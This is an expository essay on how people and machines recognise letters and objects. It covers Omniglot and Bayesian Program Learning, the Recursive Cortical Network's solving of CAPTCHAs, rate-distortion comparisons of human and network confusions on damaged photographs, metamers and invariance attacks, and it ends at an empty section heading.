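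*Emergent Letter Perception* (McGraw and Hofstadter, 1996) briefly describes a later experiment that isolates the effect of knowing the alphabet. People saw a letter and different ways of dividing it, and they preferred parts that matched the letter's roles over parts favoured by general rules of visual grouping. The preference disappeared when the experimenters flipped or inverted the letters so that they no longer looked like letters. The geometry was the same in both cases, so people's knowledge of letters must have affected how they divided the shapes.

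McGraw and Hofstadter also built a program that recognises letters by finding roles. It first joins neighbouring segments with simulated glue, using more on straight joints than on corners, and then shakes the shape until it breaks at the weak joints. It gives each piece labels such as "tall", "straight" and "left side", which together suggest a role such as a left-hand post. The roles compete for pieces, and a piece may take a segment from its neighbour to fit a role better. If a piece suggests no role, the program breaks it up again. The program then checks how the filled roles are arranged and picks the letter they match best.

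On 544 grid letters, the program was right 76.6% of the time and people 80.1%. It did better than people on conventional letters (94% to 85%) but worse on stylised ones (51% to 65%), the unusual letters that the theory was meant to explain. Unlike a classifier, though, it can report more than the label "t", such as that the crossbar is too short or the top of the post is bent.

### The Omniglot test

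Everyone in these experiments had known the alphabet since childhood. In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum released Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems, to study how people and machines learn new characters. *Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised* (2026), which uses Omniglot to measure how similar different scripts are, reports that twenty people drew each character and that each drawing is a black-and-white image of 105 by 105 pixels, or 11,025 bits.

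In the best-known task, one-shot classification, a person or program sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character, then has to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, all drawn by someone else. *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning* (2019) follows a procedure with 20 rounds of 20 such choices, 400 in total. Each answer contains only about 4.3 bits, but a classifier with fixed labels can't give it, because it has no label for a character it has never seen.

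Lake and his colleagues wanted one model that could also work out the strokes of a drawing, draw new examples of a character, invent characters that suit a given alphabet, and invent characters freely.

### Recognition by working out a drawing program

Their own model, Bayesian Program Learning or BPL, represents each character as a short program for drawing it. To produce an image, the model goes through five steps:

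1. It chooses how many strokes the character has. A stroke lasts from when the pen touches the paper until it lifts.
2. It builds each stroke out of small movements, such as a straight line down or a hook to the left, from a library of movements that people commonly make.
3. It chooses a relation for each stroke after the first. The stroke can begin at the start or end of an earlier stroke, somewhere along it, or away from it.
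4. It varies the movements and positions slightly, because nobody draws a character the same way twice. This variation is called motor noise.
5. It turns the pen's path into ink and the ink into pixels, with a small chance that any pixel comes out wrong.

The first three steps define the character, and the last two define a particular drawing of it. BPL learned from 964 characters in 30 alphabets which movements, relations and variations are common. The data included recordings of the pen's movements as well as the finished images.

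Recognition runs the other way. BPL thins the ink to lines one pixel wide, traces many possible routes along them, and keeps the few that make the most plausible drawing programs. A T, for instance, could be a bar and then a post, or one long stroke that doubles back on itself. Bayes' rule weighs the possibilities:

P(program | image) ∝ P(image | program) × P(program)

The first factor on the right measures how well the program accounts for the ink, and the second measures how common such programs are. Both versions of the T account for the ink, but people rarely draw it in one stroke, so the two-stroke version scores higher.

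To match a new drawing to one of 20 candidates, BPL infers a program from each candidate and computes how probable the new drawing is under that program, allowing the strokes to vary as much as motor noise usually makes them. Suppose that one candidate's program gives the new drawing a probability of 2^−400 and the next best gives it 2^−430. Both numbers are tiny because any exact image is improbable, but the first is about a billion (2^30) times larger, so BPL picks the first candidate.

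This rival to compression can itself be written as compression because, as *A Theory of Human-Like Few-Shot Learning* (2023) points out, the negative logarithm of a Bayesian score is a description length. Storing the new drawing takes 400 additional bits for someone who already has the first candidate's program and 430 for someone who has the second's. The gzip distance uses the same kind of measurement, but gzip looks for repeated bytes, while BPL uses a model of how hands move pens.

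### Error rates

*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed the first three years of work on Omniglot and collected error rates for choices within a single alphabet. Some networks trained on distorted copies of the characters or on extra characters made by rotating the originals in steps of 90 degrees.

| Recogniser | 30 alphabets | 30 alphabets plus altered copies | 5 alphabets |
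|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | – | 4.2% |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | – | 23.2% |
| Siamese network | – | 8.0% | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 6.0% | 30.1% |
| Recursive Cortical Network | 7.3% | – | – |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | 1.5% | – |

(The figures for five alphabets are averages over two different sets of five.)

People made errors in 4.5% of choices and BPL in 3.3%, but that doesn't show that BPL is better. The volunteers answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy, and BPL's error rate amounts to only about 13 mistakes in 400 choices.

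The last column is the most informative because training on five alphabets is closer to human experience than training on thirty. Most people can write only one or a few. BPL hardly got worse with five, while the prototypical network's error rate more than doubled. A prototypical network turns each image into a code and picks the candidate with the nearest code, so it directly tests recognition by compact codes. After training on only five alphabets, its codes didn't separate unfamiliar characters very well.

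The comparison favors BPL, however. BPL learned from pen recordings that the networks never saw, and its designers built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes that join in certain ways. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are controversial, but argue in their defense that people don't learn characters from scratch either.

Many of the lower published error rates come from an easier test, in which the 20 choices belong to different alphabets. The prototypical network had an error rate of 4.0% on that test when trained on more characters.

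Networks have since reached human accuracy on the harder version too. In 2017, the attentive recurrent comparator, which alternates between views of two images, had a lower error rate than people, but only when trained on heavily altered images. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) describes a network that did not need the altered images. It compares small regions of two images and the relations between those regions, and it was more accurate than both people and BPL. A recogniser can therefore reach human accuracy on new characters without a model of drawing, though comparing relations between parts has something in common with Hofstadter's roles.

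Much simpler methods do fairly well if they use strokes. *A Theory of Human-Like Few-Shot Learning* describes a method that divides each character into strokes, fits a smooth curve to each stroke, and picks the candidate whose curves are closest. It chose correctly among 20 characters 92.25% of the time. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes a method that produced convincing new drawings without background training, and reports that its classification was good but not excellent.

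On the other four tasks, BPL's advantage lasted longer. In Lake and colleagues' "visual Turing tests", judges tried to tell BPL's drawings from people's, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges were right 52% of the time for new examples of a character, 49% for new characters in the style of an alphabet, and 59% when they compared the strokes BPL inferred with the strokes people made. The generative networks of the time drew examples that varied too much or too little, and networks trained only to classify couldn't draw at all.

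The survey *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) still presents BPL as a model with human-level accuracy, but it also describes a limitation of such methods. Restricting a model to one class of concepts makes learning more efficient, because there are fewer possibilities to search. But knowledge of pen strokes doesn't help a model learn to recognise a new fruit, whereas people learn concepts of almost any kind from very few examples.

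### Do readers recover the strokes?

BPL's success shows that working out the strokes is a good way to recognise handwriting, but not that readers do it. In 1983, the psychologist Jennifer Freyd tested this more directly. Volunteers learned made-up characters by watching them appear stroke by stroke, and different groups saw the same characters drawn in different ways. They then recognised still, distorted versions faster when the distortion was one that their group's drawing method would tend to produce. For instance, a hurried writer may overshoot the end of a stroke but is unlikely to overshoot its beginning, so a stray tail looks more natural where the stroke ended than where it began.

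Those volunteers had watched the characters being drawn. In 1988, Babcock and Freyd reported that people could also pick up information about the drawing method from finished characters alone.

Other evidence links reading to the movements of writing. A talk at a 2019 Vision Sciences Society symposium covered findings that the motor plans people use to write letters may be strongly linked to recognising them. In *The Unwritten Benchmark* (2026), people read handwriting from video of the writer's movements. They read about 85% of samples correctly in a standard style, 94% when the writer went over each stroke twice, and 66% in cursive. Several said that the styles they used themselves were easier. AI models that take video as input did badly throughout. Readers of handwriting on a page, however, see only traces of the movement.

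Overall, the evidence suggests that people use the direction of strokes when it's available, but doesn't show that they need it. People read printed type that was never drawn with a pen, and many can read letters they have never learned to write.

### Socks and CAPTCHAs

For many years, websites relied on the gap between human and machine recognition by using CAPTCHAs, tests meant to let people in and keep programs out. The classic CAPTCHA asks the visitor to type a row of distorted letters.

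CAPTCHAs came up in a 2008 online argument about free will, now archived on LessWrong. Yudkowsky had asked people to explain why they believe they have free will, in steps that aren't themselves confusing. His example of an easy case was the belief that one is wearing socks: light bounces off the socks and enters the eyes, and the brain registers them. A reader objected that this skips the most mysterious step, because nobody could explain how brains recognise socks that are blurred, turned around, discoloured or full of holes. As evidence, the reader pointed out that the blog's CAPTCHA worked against spam, and argued that if anyone understood recognition, somebody could have written a program to get past it.

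Others replied that researchers had already broken several real CAPTCHAs. The reader answered that each of their programs worked on one particular design, while people can read almost any. They also discussed AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its input by considering every possible program and giving more weight to shorter ones. The reader accepted that AIXI could identify objects given unlimited computing time. But a brain recognises socks almost at once, so it can't be using that method.

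This last point applies to any theory that explains recognition by short descriptions. AIXI is about as pure an example of recognition by compression as anyone has proposed, but no computer can run it. Even if the best explanation of an image is the shortest one, that doesn't explain how a brain or program finds it in a fraction of a second.

*The End is Nigh*, by Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, credits research from 2005 with showing that programs consistently beat people at recognising single distorted characters. CAPTCHAs worked because programs still had difficulty with segmentation, which means finding where each letter ends and the next begins.

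Segmentation is hard because the right places to cut a row into letters depend on what the letters are, and a program that cuts before recognising them does not yet have that information. An r that touches an n looks much like an m, and a c that touches an l looks like a d. If a row of eight letters is 200 pixels wide and each boundary is a straight vertical cut between pixels, there are about 2 trillion ways to place the seven cuts, so specifying one takes about 41 bits. Naming the eight letters takes only 38 bits. Real letters have similar widths, which rules out most of those cuts, but the program still has to work out where the letters divide, even though its answer doesn't include the boundaries.

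Crowding in peripheral vision is much the same problem, but when people look directly at something, they usually solve it without noticing. For example, they have to separate a sock from the carpet to recognise it as a sock.

### The Recursive Cortical Network

Vicarious, a company that Dileep George helped to lead, built the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), which finds and recognises letters at the same time. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) describes RCN as a generative model with features borrowed from the visual cortex.

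RCN models an object's outline separately from its surface, so an A can be solid, striped or hollow. It builds outlines from short edges, which combine into corners and curves and then into whole letters. Each piece can move slightly, as a feature can with pooling in a digit classifier. But RCN also connects neighbouring pieces so that they move together, which lets an outline bend without breaking. Ordinary pooling lacks these connections and may accept a letter whose parts have moved apart.

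To read a row of letters, RCN first makes a quick pass that suggests possible letters in various places. It then works backwards from each suggestion to find the edges in the image that the letter would account for. Finally, it looks for the set of letters that best accounts for the whole row. If an m accounts for a group of edges, an r and an n can't also account for them. Choosing the letters also determines the boundaries between them, so the program doesn't have to find those first.

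One version of RCN solved 66.6% of the test images from reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA system, and between 57% and 64% of those from three other systems. Researchers considered a CAPTCHA ineffective if a program could solve 1%. The Axios article *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do* reports that people solved 87.4% of the reCAPTCHAs and that RCN needed only five training examples per character.

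These scores count a whole row as wrong if any letter is wrong, so they understate how accurately the system recognises individual letters. If a row has eight letters and errors are independent, a program that gets 95% of letters right will solve about 66% of rows. People would need to get about 98% of letters right to solve 87% of rows.

Other neural networks had higher accuracy on CAPTCHAs than RCN, but they needed far more data, and the ones Vicarious tested became much less accurate when the letters were spaced slightly further apart, whereas RCN did not. On a test of reading text in photographs, a competing network used about 300 times as much training data as RCN for similar or slightly better accuracy. Part of this difference arises because RCN's designers built in the assumption that objects have outlines and surfaces and stand in front of backgrounds, which other networks have to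 learn from images.

George told Axios that such systems needed much more work before they could do what deep learning already did well. Since then, most of the progress has come instead from very large networks that learn from enormous collections of images and have few built-in assumptions about outlines. Google and others had already retired text CAPTCHAs by 2017, and general-purpose AI models now routinely read distorted text.

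This doesn't settle the question of the socks, even if it seems to meet the standard the reader set in 2008. The reader wanted understandable steps, and a program can pass the test without providing any. RCN comes closer than most programs to providing them, because it can show which edges it assigned to which letter.

### Is a drawing program a compact code?

Suppose the library contains 1,000 movements and a character has two strokes of two movements each. Naming the four movements takes about 40 bits, and specifying the number of strokes and how they join might take another 10. The drawing program is then about 50 bits long, compared with 11,025 bits for the raw image. It could be shorter still if common movements had shorter codes.

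A label is shorter than that, since picking one of Omniglot's 1,623 characters takes 10.7 bits. But a label works only for characters already on the list. When a character is new, the program can represent the category before it has a name.

The program also keeps many details that a label drops, including the number of strokes, their order and direction, and the points where they join. These details let BPL draw new examples. The program leaves out the wobble, slant and thickness of one person's drawing, which BPL records separately as motor noise and ink. Adding those records and a list of corrections makes the code longer, but it then loses no information.

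The program includes the order of the strokes, which isn't strictly in the image. A reader can rarely tell from a finished T whether the writer drew the bar first. BPL infers the order from what it has learned about other characters, much as someone who hears the word "human" assumes fingernails.

The 50 bits also leave out the library of movements and everything else BPL learned from its 964 background characters. Burfoot's rule would count the bits needed to encode this knowledge too, so the knowledge could shorten the total description only if it were used for many characters. The library then lets BPL describe each new character in few bits.

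## People and networks tested on the same damaged images

Two equally accurate recognisers may rely on different evidence. A photograph of a cat contains the cat's outline, the texture of its fur and perhaps a sofa behind it, and any of these may be enough to identify the cat. Damaging the photograph removes some of this evidence, and the resulting mistakes show what a recogniser was relying on. If people and networks compress images the same way, they should discard much the same information and make much the same mistakes.

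In *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) tested whether people and networks share one principle, using rate-distortion theory, which describes the fewest bits needed to keep errors within a given limit. They took about 168,000 human answers from experiments that Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in 2018 and 2021. People and 18 networks had sorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, chair and clock. The experimenters had altered the photographs in 12 ways, including blur, noise, lower contrast and rotation, most of them at several levels of severity. Caglar and colleagues concluded that people and networks follow the same principle of lossy compression but trade bits against errors differently.

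### From a confusion matrix to a curve

The analysis starts with a confusion matrix for each recogniser, kind of damage and level of severity. The pattern of mistakes affects how much information the answers contain about the true category. Perfect answers in a 16-way choice contain 4 bits each. Suppose a recogniser is right 70% of the time, roughly the human average in these experiments. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other 15 categories, each answer contains about 1.9 bits on average. If it mistakes each category only for one lookalike, and that lookalike only for the first, as with cats and dogs, the average is about 3.1 bits.

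The next step assigns a penalty, ρ(x,y), to answering y when the picture shows x. As in Sims's work on human confusions, the researchers infer these penalties from the recogniser's mistakes. They assume that a recogniser avoids mistakes with high penalties, so they infer low penalties for frequent mistakes.

They then use his formula to calculate how an ideal recogniser with those costs would behave:

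q(y|x) = p(y) e^(−λρ(x,y)) / Z(x)

Here q(y|x) is the probability of answering y to a picture of x, and λ sets the weight given to costs. When λ is near zero, the recogniser's answers hardly depend on the picture and contain almost no information about it. When λ is very large, the recogniser makes almost no mistakes and needs close to 4 bits. Each value of λ gives an average cost D and a number of bits R, which together make one point on a curve.

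Caglar and colleagues describe the curve by three numbers. The first is its median slope, β, which gives the number of extra bits needed to lower the average cost by one unit. It is unrelated to the β of the information bottleneck. The second is κ, the variance of the slopes along the curve. Suppose one curve has three stretches with slopes of −2, −2 and −2, and another has slopes of −1, −2 and −6. Both have a β of −2, but κ is 0 for the first curve and about 4.7 for the second, where the last improvements take many more bits than the early ones. They read a low κ as a sign that a recogniser loses accuracy gradually, and a high κ as a sign that its accuracy collapses suddenly. The third number is the area under the curve, which they call efficiency.

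### Steeper and more uneven curves

Most networks had steeper and more uneven curves than people. This selection shows median differences from people on matching sets of images:

| Network | Accuracy | Size of β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9, which uses only small patches of the image | 34 points lower | 2.7 times | 79 times |
| GoogLeNet, a standard network from 2014 | About the same | 2.0 times | 2.1 times |
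| CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions | About the same | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| ViT-L/16, a large transformer | 10 points higher | About the same | About the same |
| ResNet-50 trained on many kinds of noise | 18 points higher | About the same | 0.7 times |

("About the same" means that the difference was not statistically significant.)

GoogLeNet and CLIP are the most informative cases because they were about as accurate as people but had different curves. Two recognisers can therefore have the same score but different patterns of mistakes.

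Caglar and colleagues also claim that only human vision combines gradual trade-offs with high efficiency, but their tables don't support this well. ViT-L/16 and two other large networks were statistically indistinguishable from people in both β and κ, and had a larger area under the curve. Transformers fall behind people in κ only after a statistical adjustment for their higher accuracy.

The area is also a doubtful measure of efficiency. As a control, the researchers tested ten networks with random weights. The networks were right 6.2% of the time, the same as guessing, and eight of them gave one answer to every picture, much like the recogniser that always answers "7". Across all ten, κ averaged about 19,000 times the human value, so it does distinguish them from people. But the area under their curves averaged 0.29, almost the same as the 0.28 for people.

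Each curve is also calculated from a single confusion matrix, so it doesn't show what happens as an image gets worse. When Caglar and colleagues compared κ with the actual loss of accuracy, the result depended on the kind of damage, so κ can't be a general measure of graceful failure. Recognisers with a higher κ lost accuracy more suddenly under noise and blur, but more gradually under low contrast and phase scrambling, which shifts an image's light and dark stripes out of position.

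β and κ also depend partly on the researchers' arbitrary choice of which λ values to try, because in theory λ sets the slope at each point on the curve. In a companion study, *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) report that changing the range of λ altered κ by up to four orders of magnitude. The ranking of results by κ stayed much the same, so comparisons within one study are more trustworthy than the values themselves.

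### Could the fit have failed?

If the analysis would have found compression in any recogniser, then finding it in both people and networks is no evidence of a shared principle. Sims's almost perfect fits raised the same doubt, and a theorem makes it precise. Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli (2003), in *To Code, or Not to Code*, set out which costs make a given pattern of answers the best possible use of its bits. Writing x for the true category and y for the answer, the costs must have the form

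d(x,y) = −c log₂ p(x|y) + d₀(x)

where p(x|y) is the probability that the picture showed x when the answer was y, c is any positive number, and d₀(x) can be anything. Anyone with a confusion matrix and the frequencies of the categories can calculate such costs. If the answers contain no information at all, any costs will do.

If 1s and 7s are equally common and a recogniser names each correctly 80% of the time, the formula with c = 1 gives right answers a penalty of 0.32 and wrong ones 2.32. Subtracting 0.32 from both leaves penalties of 0 and 2. For a recogniser that calls 80% of 1s "7" and 80% of 7s "1", the same calculation gives wrong answers a penalty of 0 and right ones 2. With those penalties, it is also an optimal compressor.

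Caglar and colleagues' procedure is less permissive than this. It favours costs that are close to zero for right answers and roughly equal in both directions, so it would fit the perverse recogniser badly. It fitted every group well, with a typical error of between 0.010 and 0.032 in the predicted probability of a confusion (0.018 for people). But a bad fit would only have been evidence against the assumed kind of costs, because a recogniser with unusual costs could still be compressing. In the companion study, Caglar and colleagues list efficient coding as an assumption of the method, which is more accurate than calling it a result.

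Caglar and colleagues fitted a new loss function to each confusion matrix. They could have tested for a common principle by inferring the loss function at one level of damage and using it to predict the mistakes at another, as Sims did for spoken consonants in noise. Without a prediction that could have failed, their evidence for that principle is much weaker than their evidence that people and networks make different mistakes.

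### One-way confusions

The companion study examines the mistakes more directly by comparing how often a recogniser mistakes cats for dogs with how often it mistakes dogs for cats, and likewise for each of the 120 pairs among the 16 categories. If the recogniser mistakes 9% of blurred cats for dogs and 5% of blurred dogs for cats, that pair has a one-way difference of 4 percentage points.

In the data from 2018, people showed some difference in 71% of pairs and networks in 54%. When there was a difference, it averaged 4.2 points for people and 14.1 for networks. With little evidence available, networks tended to give the same few answers, which changed with the type of damage. ResNet-152, a standard network, answered "dog" too often under one kind of warping, "dog" and "keyboard" under noise, and "bottle", "chair" and "clock" when only fine detail was left. Overall, the three most common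 wrong answers made up 63% of errors in networks and 41% in people.

The finding about the size of the differences is solid because it held for each person separately, with averages between 2.4 and 4.3 points, compared with 12 to 15 for standard networks. The number of pairs that showed a difference is weaker evidence. Any difference counted, however small, so the number rises with the number of answers collected, and the human figure combined several people's answers. When Caglar and colleagues cut the combined data down to the number of answers one person gave, people showed a difference in only about a third of pairs, fewer than the networks.

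Training on noisy images made the networks' one-way differences as small as people's or smaller, but they were still spread over fewer pairs than people's. Large recent networks, including transformers and CLIP, also had more lopsided confusions than people. This suggests that better recognition doesn't automatically lead to more human-like confusions.

### The gap in accuracy has closed

When Geirhos and colleagues published their first experiments in 2018, networks were much less accurate than people on damaged images. People saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. They beat three standard networks on almost every kind of damage, and the gap widened as the damage got worse.

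Networks trained on one kind of noise did better than people on that kind, but the benefit was narrow. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount. The two look much alike to people. The network had learned to ignore only one of the many similar kinds of noise that people can ignore.

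By 2021 the best networks outperformed people on most of the tests. The largest gains had come from training on far more images, up to a billion. But those images came from the web, where blurred and noisy pictures are common, so the networks may have seen such damage before. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six kinds of damage that hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers.

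The study tested 58 vision networks, and 19 people who could earn a bonus for accuracy. The best network and the best person did about equally well on the mosaics, the vertical lines, and a "glitch" effect, though people still did better on the most severe vertical lines. The best network won by a wide margin on the stickers, the overlapping geometric shapes, and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. People therefore no longer have a general advantage at recognising damaged photographs.

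Li and colleagues also showed that a recogniser can fail on an image that still contains the evidence it needs. Further training on other photographs with the same damage raised a large network's accuracy from 24.6% to 67.4% on the sticker images and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. Training can't restore information that the damage has destroyed, so the original network had failed to use evidence that was still in the images.

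Equal accuracy hasn't made the mistakes equal. Researchers compare them using error consistency, which measures how far two recognisers agree on which images are hard, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two recognisers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images. If they instead agree on 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Li and colleagues found values between 0 and about 0.4 for people and networks, the same range as in 2021. They concluded that the best networks now succeed by strategies less like people's, probably including the use of background pixels.

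A low value is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 images, grouping them by how hard people found them. In 11 of the 65 combinations of damage and severity, people were not reliably better than chance. In the hardest group, people also largely stopped agreeing with one another, so differences between people and networks on those images are weak evidence about strategy. Caglar and colleagues used the same data and probably included some of those images.

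On images that people found hard but still possible to recognize, networks agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. But under mild damage, when a network and a person were both wrong, several networks chose the same wrong category as the person almost as often as a second person would. Networks trained on both pictures and text were the most consistently human-like. For the other types of network, Xu and colleagues report in their abstract that convolutional networks were closer to people under mild damage and transformers were closer under severe damage, but they report the reverse in their introduction.

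### The smallest recognisable patches

Shimon Ullman and colleagues (2016) removed parts of images, rather than blurring or adding noise to the whole, to find how little people need to see to recognise an object. They began with a recognisable patch of a photograph and made five reduced versions, four by cropping it by 20% towards a different corner and one by lowering its resolution by 20%. If people could still name the object in any of these, the researchers reduced that version again. They stopped when at least half of the viewers recognised a patch but fewer than half recognised any one of its reduced versions. Each person saw only one patch from each photograph, because anyone who had seen a larger one would know the answer, so the experiment needed about 14,000 volunteers.

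The smallest recognisable patches averaged about 15 by 15 pixels. At 8 bits per pixel, such a patch takes about 1,800 bits, less than a third of what an MNIST digit takes. When a patch was reduced slightly further, the share of people who recognised it fell by 71 percentage points on average, while the recognition rate of the computer models of the time fell by only 14. The reduction often removed a single detail, such as the tip of a ship or the corner of an eye.

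This fits the evidence that people identify letters from a small number of features, because someone who relies on a few features at once can fail to recognize an object when one of them disappears, even if most of the pixels remain. It fits less well with Caglar and colleagues' description of human vision as failing gradually. Whether people fail gradually or abruptly seems to depend on what the damage removes.

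Ullman and colleagues took the models' smaller drop as evidence that they lacked something in human recognition. But the comparison was unequal because the researchers had used people's answers to choose the patches, and a patch that people can only just recognise may not be at the limit for a network. In 2021, Christina Funke and colleagues repeated the search, using a network's answers to decide where to stop, and found a similarly large drop in the network's recognition. A small cut can therefore destroy recognition in networks too, but at different points than in people.

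### Images that a network treats as the same

All these experiments use a recogniser's mistakes to infer what it ignores. Researchers can test this more directly by changing an image as much as possible without changing the recogniser's response to it. Physically different stimuli that a system can't tell apart are called metamers. In colour vision, for example, a yellow light of one wavelength and a suitable mixture of red and green light look identical to most people, because each of the three types of cone responds the same way to both.

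Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks. They showed a network a natural photograph and recorded the activity in one layer. Then they started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced almost the same activity in that layer. They kept the image only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph. Finally, they asked people to sort the images into 16 categories.

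If the network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognise these images as easily as the originals. People usually could recognise the images when the researchers had matched an early layer. When the researchers had matched a late layer, many of the images looked like static or meaningless texture to people, although the network recognised them as well as it did the photograph. Similarly, metamers made from networks that recognise spoken words often sounded like noise to people.

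Other networks often failed to recognise these images too. This matters for the idea of a shared principle because it means that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network. Chen and Bonner similarly found that most dimensions of network activity are specific to one network. Networks can evidently discard quite different information and still learn to label photographs.

People recognised the metamers more easily when they came from networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a network give the wrong answer. This training makes a network ignore changes that people barely notice, and it seems to bring its other invariances somewhat closer to those of people. But people still recognised metamers from these networks' late layers less well than natural photographs.

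The test's search starts from noise and can end at images no camera would take, so it may exaggerate how much these differences matter for ordinary photographs. The test also covers only images that a network treats as the same but people can tell apart. Rosenholtz's scrambled letters are closer to the opposite test. They keep the summary statistics that people seem to use in peripheral vision, but a digit classifier that receives every pixel could easily tell them from the originals.

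As with neural collapse, the small differences in activity that remain may still distinguish the photograph from its metamer. The experiment shows only that the network's later layers do not use them.

### Changing the digit without changing the answer

Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, who had helped build the reversible networks described earlier, used such networks to separate what a network loses from what it ignores. In 2019, he and his colleagues published work on networks that were reversible all the way to the answer. These networks turn a 784-pixel image of a digit into 784 numbers. Ten of the numbers are the scores for the ten digits, and the other 774 play no part in the answer.

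Because the network can be run backwards, one can combine the ten scores from an image of a 7 with the other 774 numbers from an image of a 3 and calculate the image that would produce them. The result looks like the 3, but the network gives it exactly the same scores as the 7. The network lost no information about either image, but its answer depended on very little of what makes a 3 look like a 3 to people.

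Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for having enough evidence in its scores but not for using all the evidence available. Once a few clues are enough to label the training images, the rest of the digit's shape can stay in the unused numbers. The researchers penalized any information about the label in those numbers, which made such images harder to create. This penalty was meant to make the answer depend on more of the image, unlike the penalty in the information bottleneck.

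An invariance attack exploits the same weakness by changing an image until people see a different digit while the network's answer stays the same. Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested such attacks on networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Some of these networks came with a mathematical guarantee that, for most test digits, changing pixels by up to 0.4 each, on a scale from 0 (blank paper) to 1 (full ink), could not alter the answer.

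A change of 0.4 is easy to see. If someone closed the two gaps on the left of a 3 with grey strokes of strength 0.4, many people would read it as an 8. If the guarantee covers that 3, the network must still classify the altered image as a 3. A stronger guarantee includes more images like this.

Tramèr and colleagues automated the search. For each test digit, their program looked for a similar training image of a different digit, shifted or rotated that image to line up with the test digit, and copied the most important differences onto the test digit, within the limit. With a limit of 0.4, people saw a different digit in fewer than two in five of the altered images. When the researchers altered digits by hand within the same limit, people read most of them as different digits. The protected networks often kept the original label on images that people read differently. Networks with stronger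 protection tended to do worse on these images than ordinary networks.

Invariance is therefore useful only when it covers the right changes. A network that ignores too little can change its answer because of specks nobody notices, while one that ignores too much can miss a whole stroke. The number of bits a network discards doesn't distinguish these failures. Neither does a limit on how far each pixel may change, because a grey stroke that makes a new digit can alter the pixels by the same amount as a grey smudge that doesn't.

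Large models that answer questions about pictures show a more everyday form of excessive invariance. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers took twelve sets of questions about pictures and blurred the pictures in seven steps. Three models gave the same answer at every step to a substantial share of the questions, even when the outlines of objects had become indistinguishable. Their accuracy on those questions hardly changed, although their overall accuracy fell by 12 to 28 points. The models evidently didn't need the detail the blur removed to answer those questions, and in some cases they may have guessed from the question alone. A model's answer can therefore stay the same under severe damage because the model makes very little use of the image.

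### Compression and meaning in word categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) made a related comparison using words instead of pictures. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, they asked whether language models group words as people do, and whether the models give up meaning for compression. They used data from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

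A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Shani and colleagues took embeddings from more than 40 models and used a standard program to group them into as many clusters as there were human categories. The clusters matched the human categories fairly well, at about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT, a small model from 2018, did at least as well as some models a hundred times its size. The models captured much less of what makes an item typical of its category. For most models, the correlation between people's typicality ratings and the similarity of an item's embedding to that of its category was below 0.2.

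To compare compression, they gave each set of categories a score, where lower is better:

bits the category gives about the item + average squared distance from the category's centre

Larger groups carry less information about each item, which lowers the first term, but they usually raise the second. The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues concluded that language models compress aggressively, while people accept less efficient categories because these preserve more meaning.

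The scoring made this result very likely. It uses distances between a model's embeddings, and the clustering program chooses categories that keep those same distances small. People formed their categories without any access to the embeddings. Their categories might look much more compact in a space based on what people know, such as how birds behave or what a piece of furniture is for.

The conclusion also fits poorly with Caglar and colleagues' work, which presents people as unusually efficient compressors. The two research groups used different materials and loss functions, and both inferred human efficiency from people's answers without measuring what their brains store. Among the language models, those with better compression scores didn't reliably do better on a broad test of knowledge.

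## Reading damaged text in context

In most of these experiments, people and programs had to recognise one thing at a time. In ordinary reading, a mark belongs to a word, a page and a document whose origin the reader often knows, and the reader can use this context to identify the mark when its shape isn't enough. This is an objection to the idea that recognition maps an image to a small code, because no mapping can identify a letter from an image that doesn't contain the information needed to identify it.

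The objection came up in a 2010 LessWrong discussion about whether chess programs understand chess. One commenter compared them with optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which turn pictures of text into text. Such a program can match each scanned character, pixel by pixel, against hundreds of stored fonts. The commenter said this produces useful software but ignores the structure of the letters.

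Another commenter replied that single characters were the wrong problem, and that programs could sometimes already name one distorted character better than most people. But a reader who knows that a page comes from an English novel, or from a report scribbled in a German hospital in the 1970s, can often supply a character that is illegible or missing. The commenter added that a program limited to letters and digits will mistake the doctors' symbol for "female", a circle above a cross, for one of those characters. The commenter suspected that reading symbols as people do is "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general intelligence, and expected OCR to split into separate programs for novels, old letters and hospital records.

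### One mark, two letters

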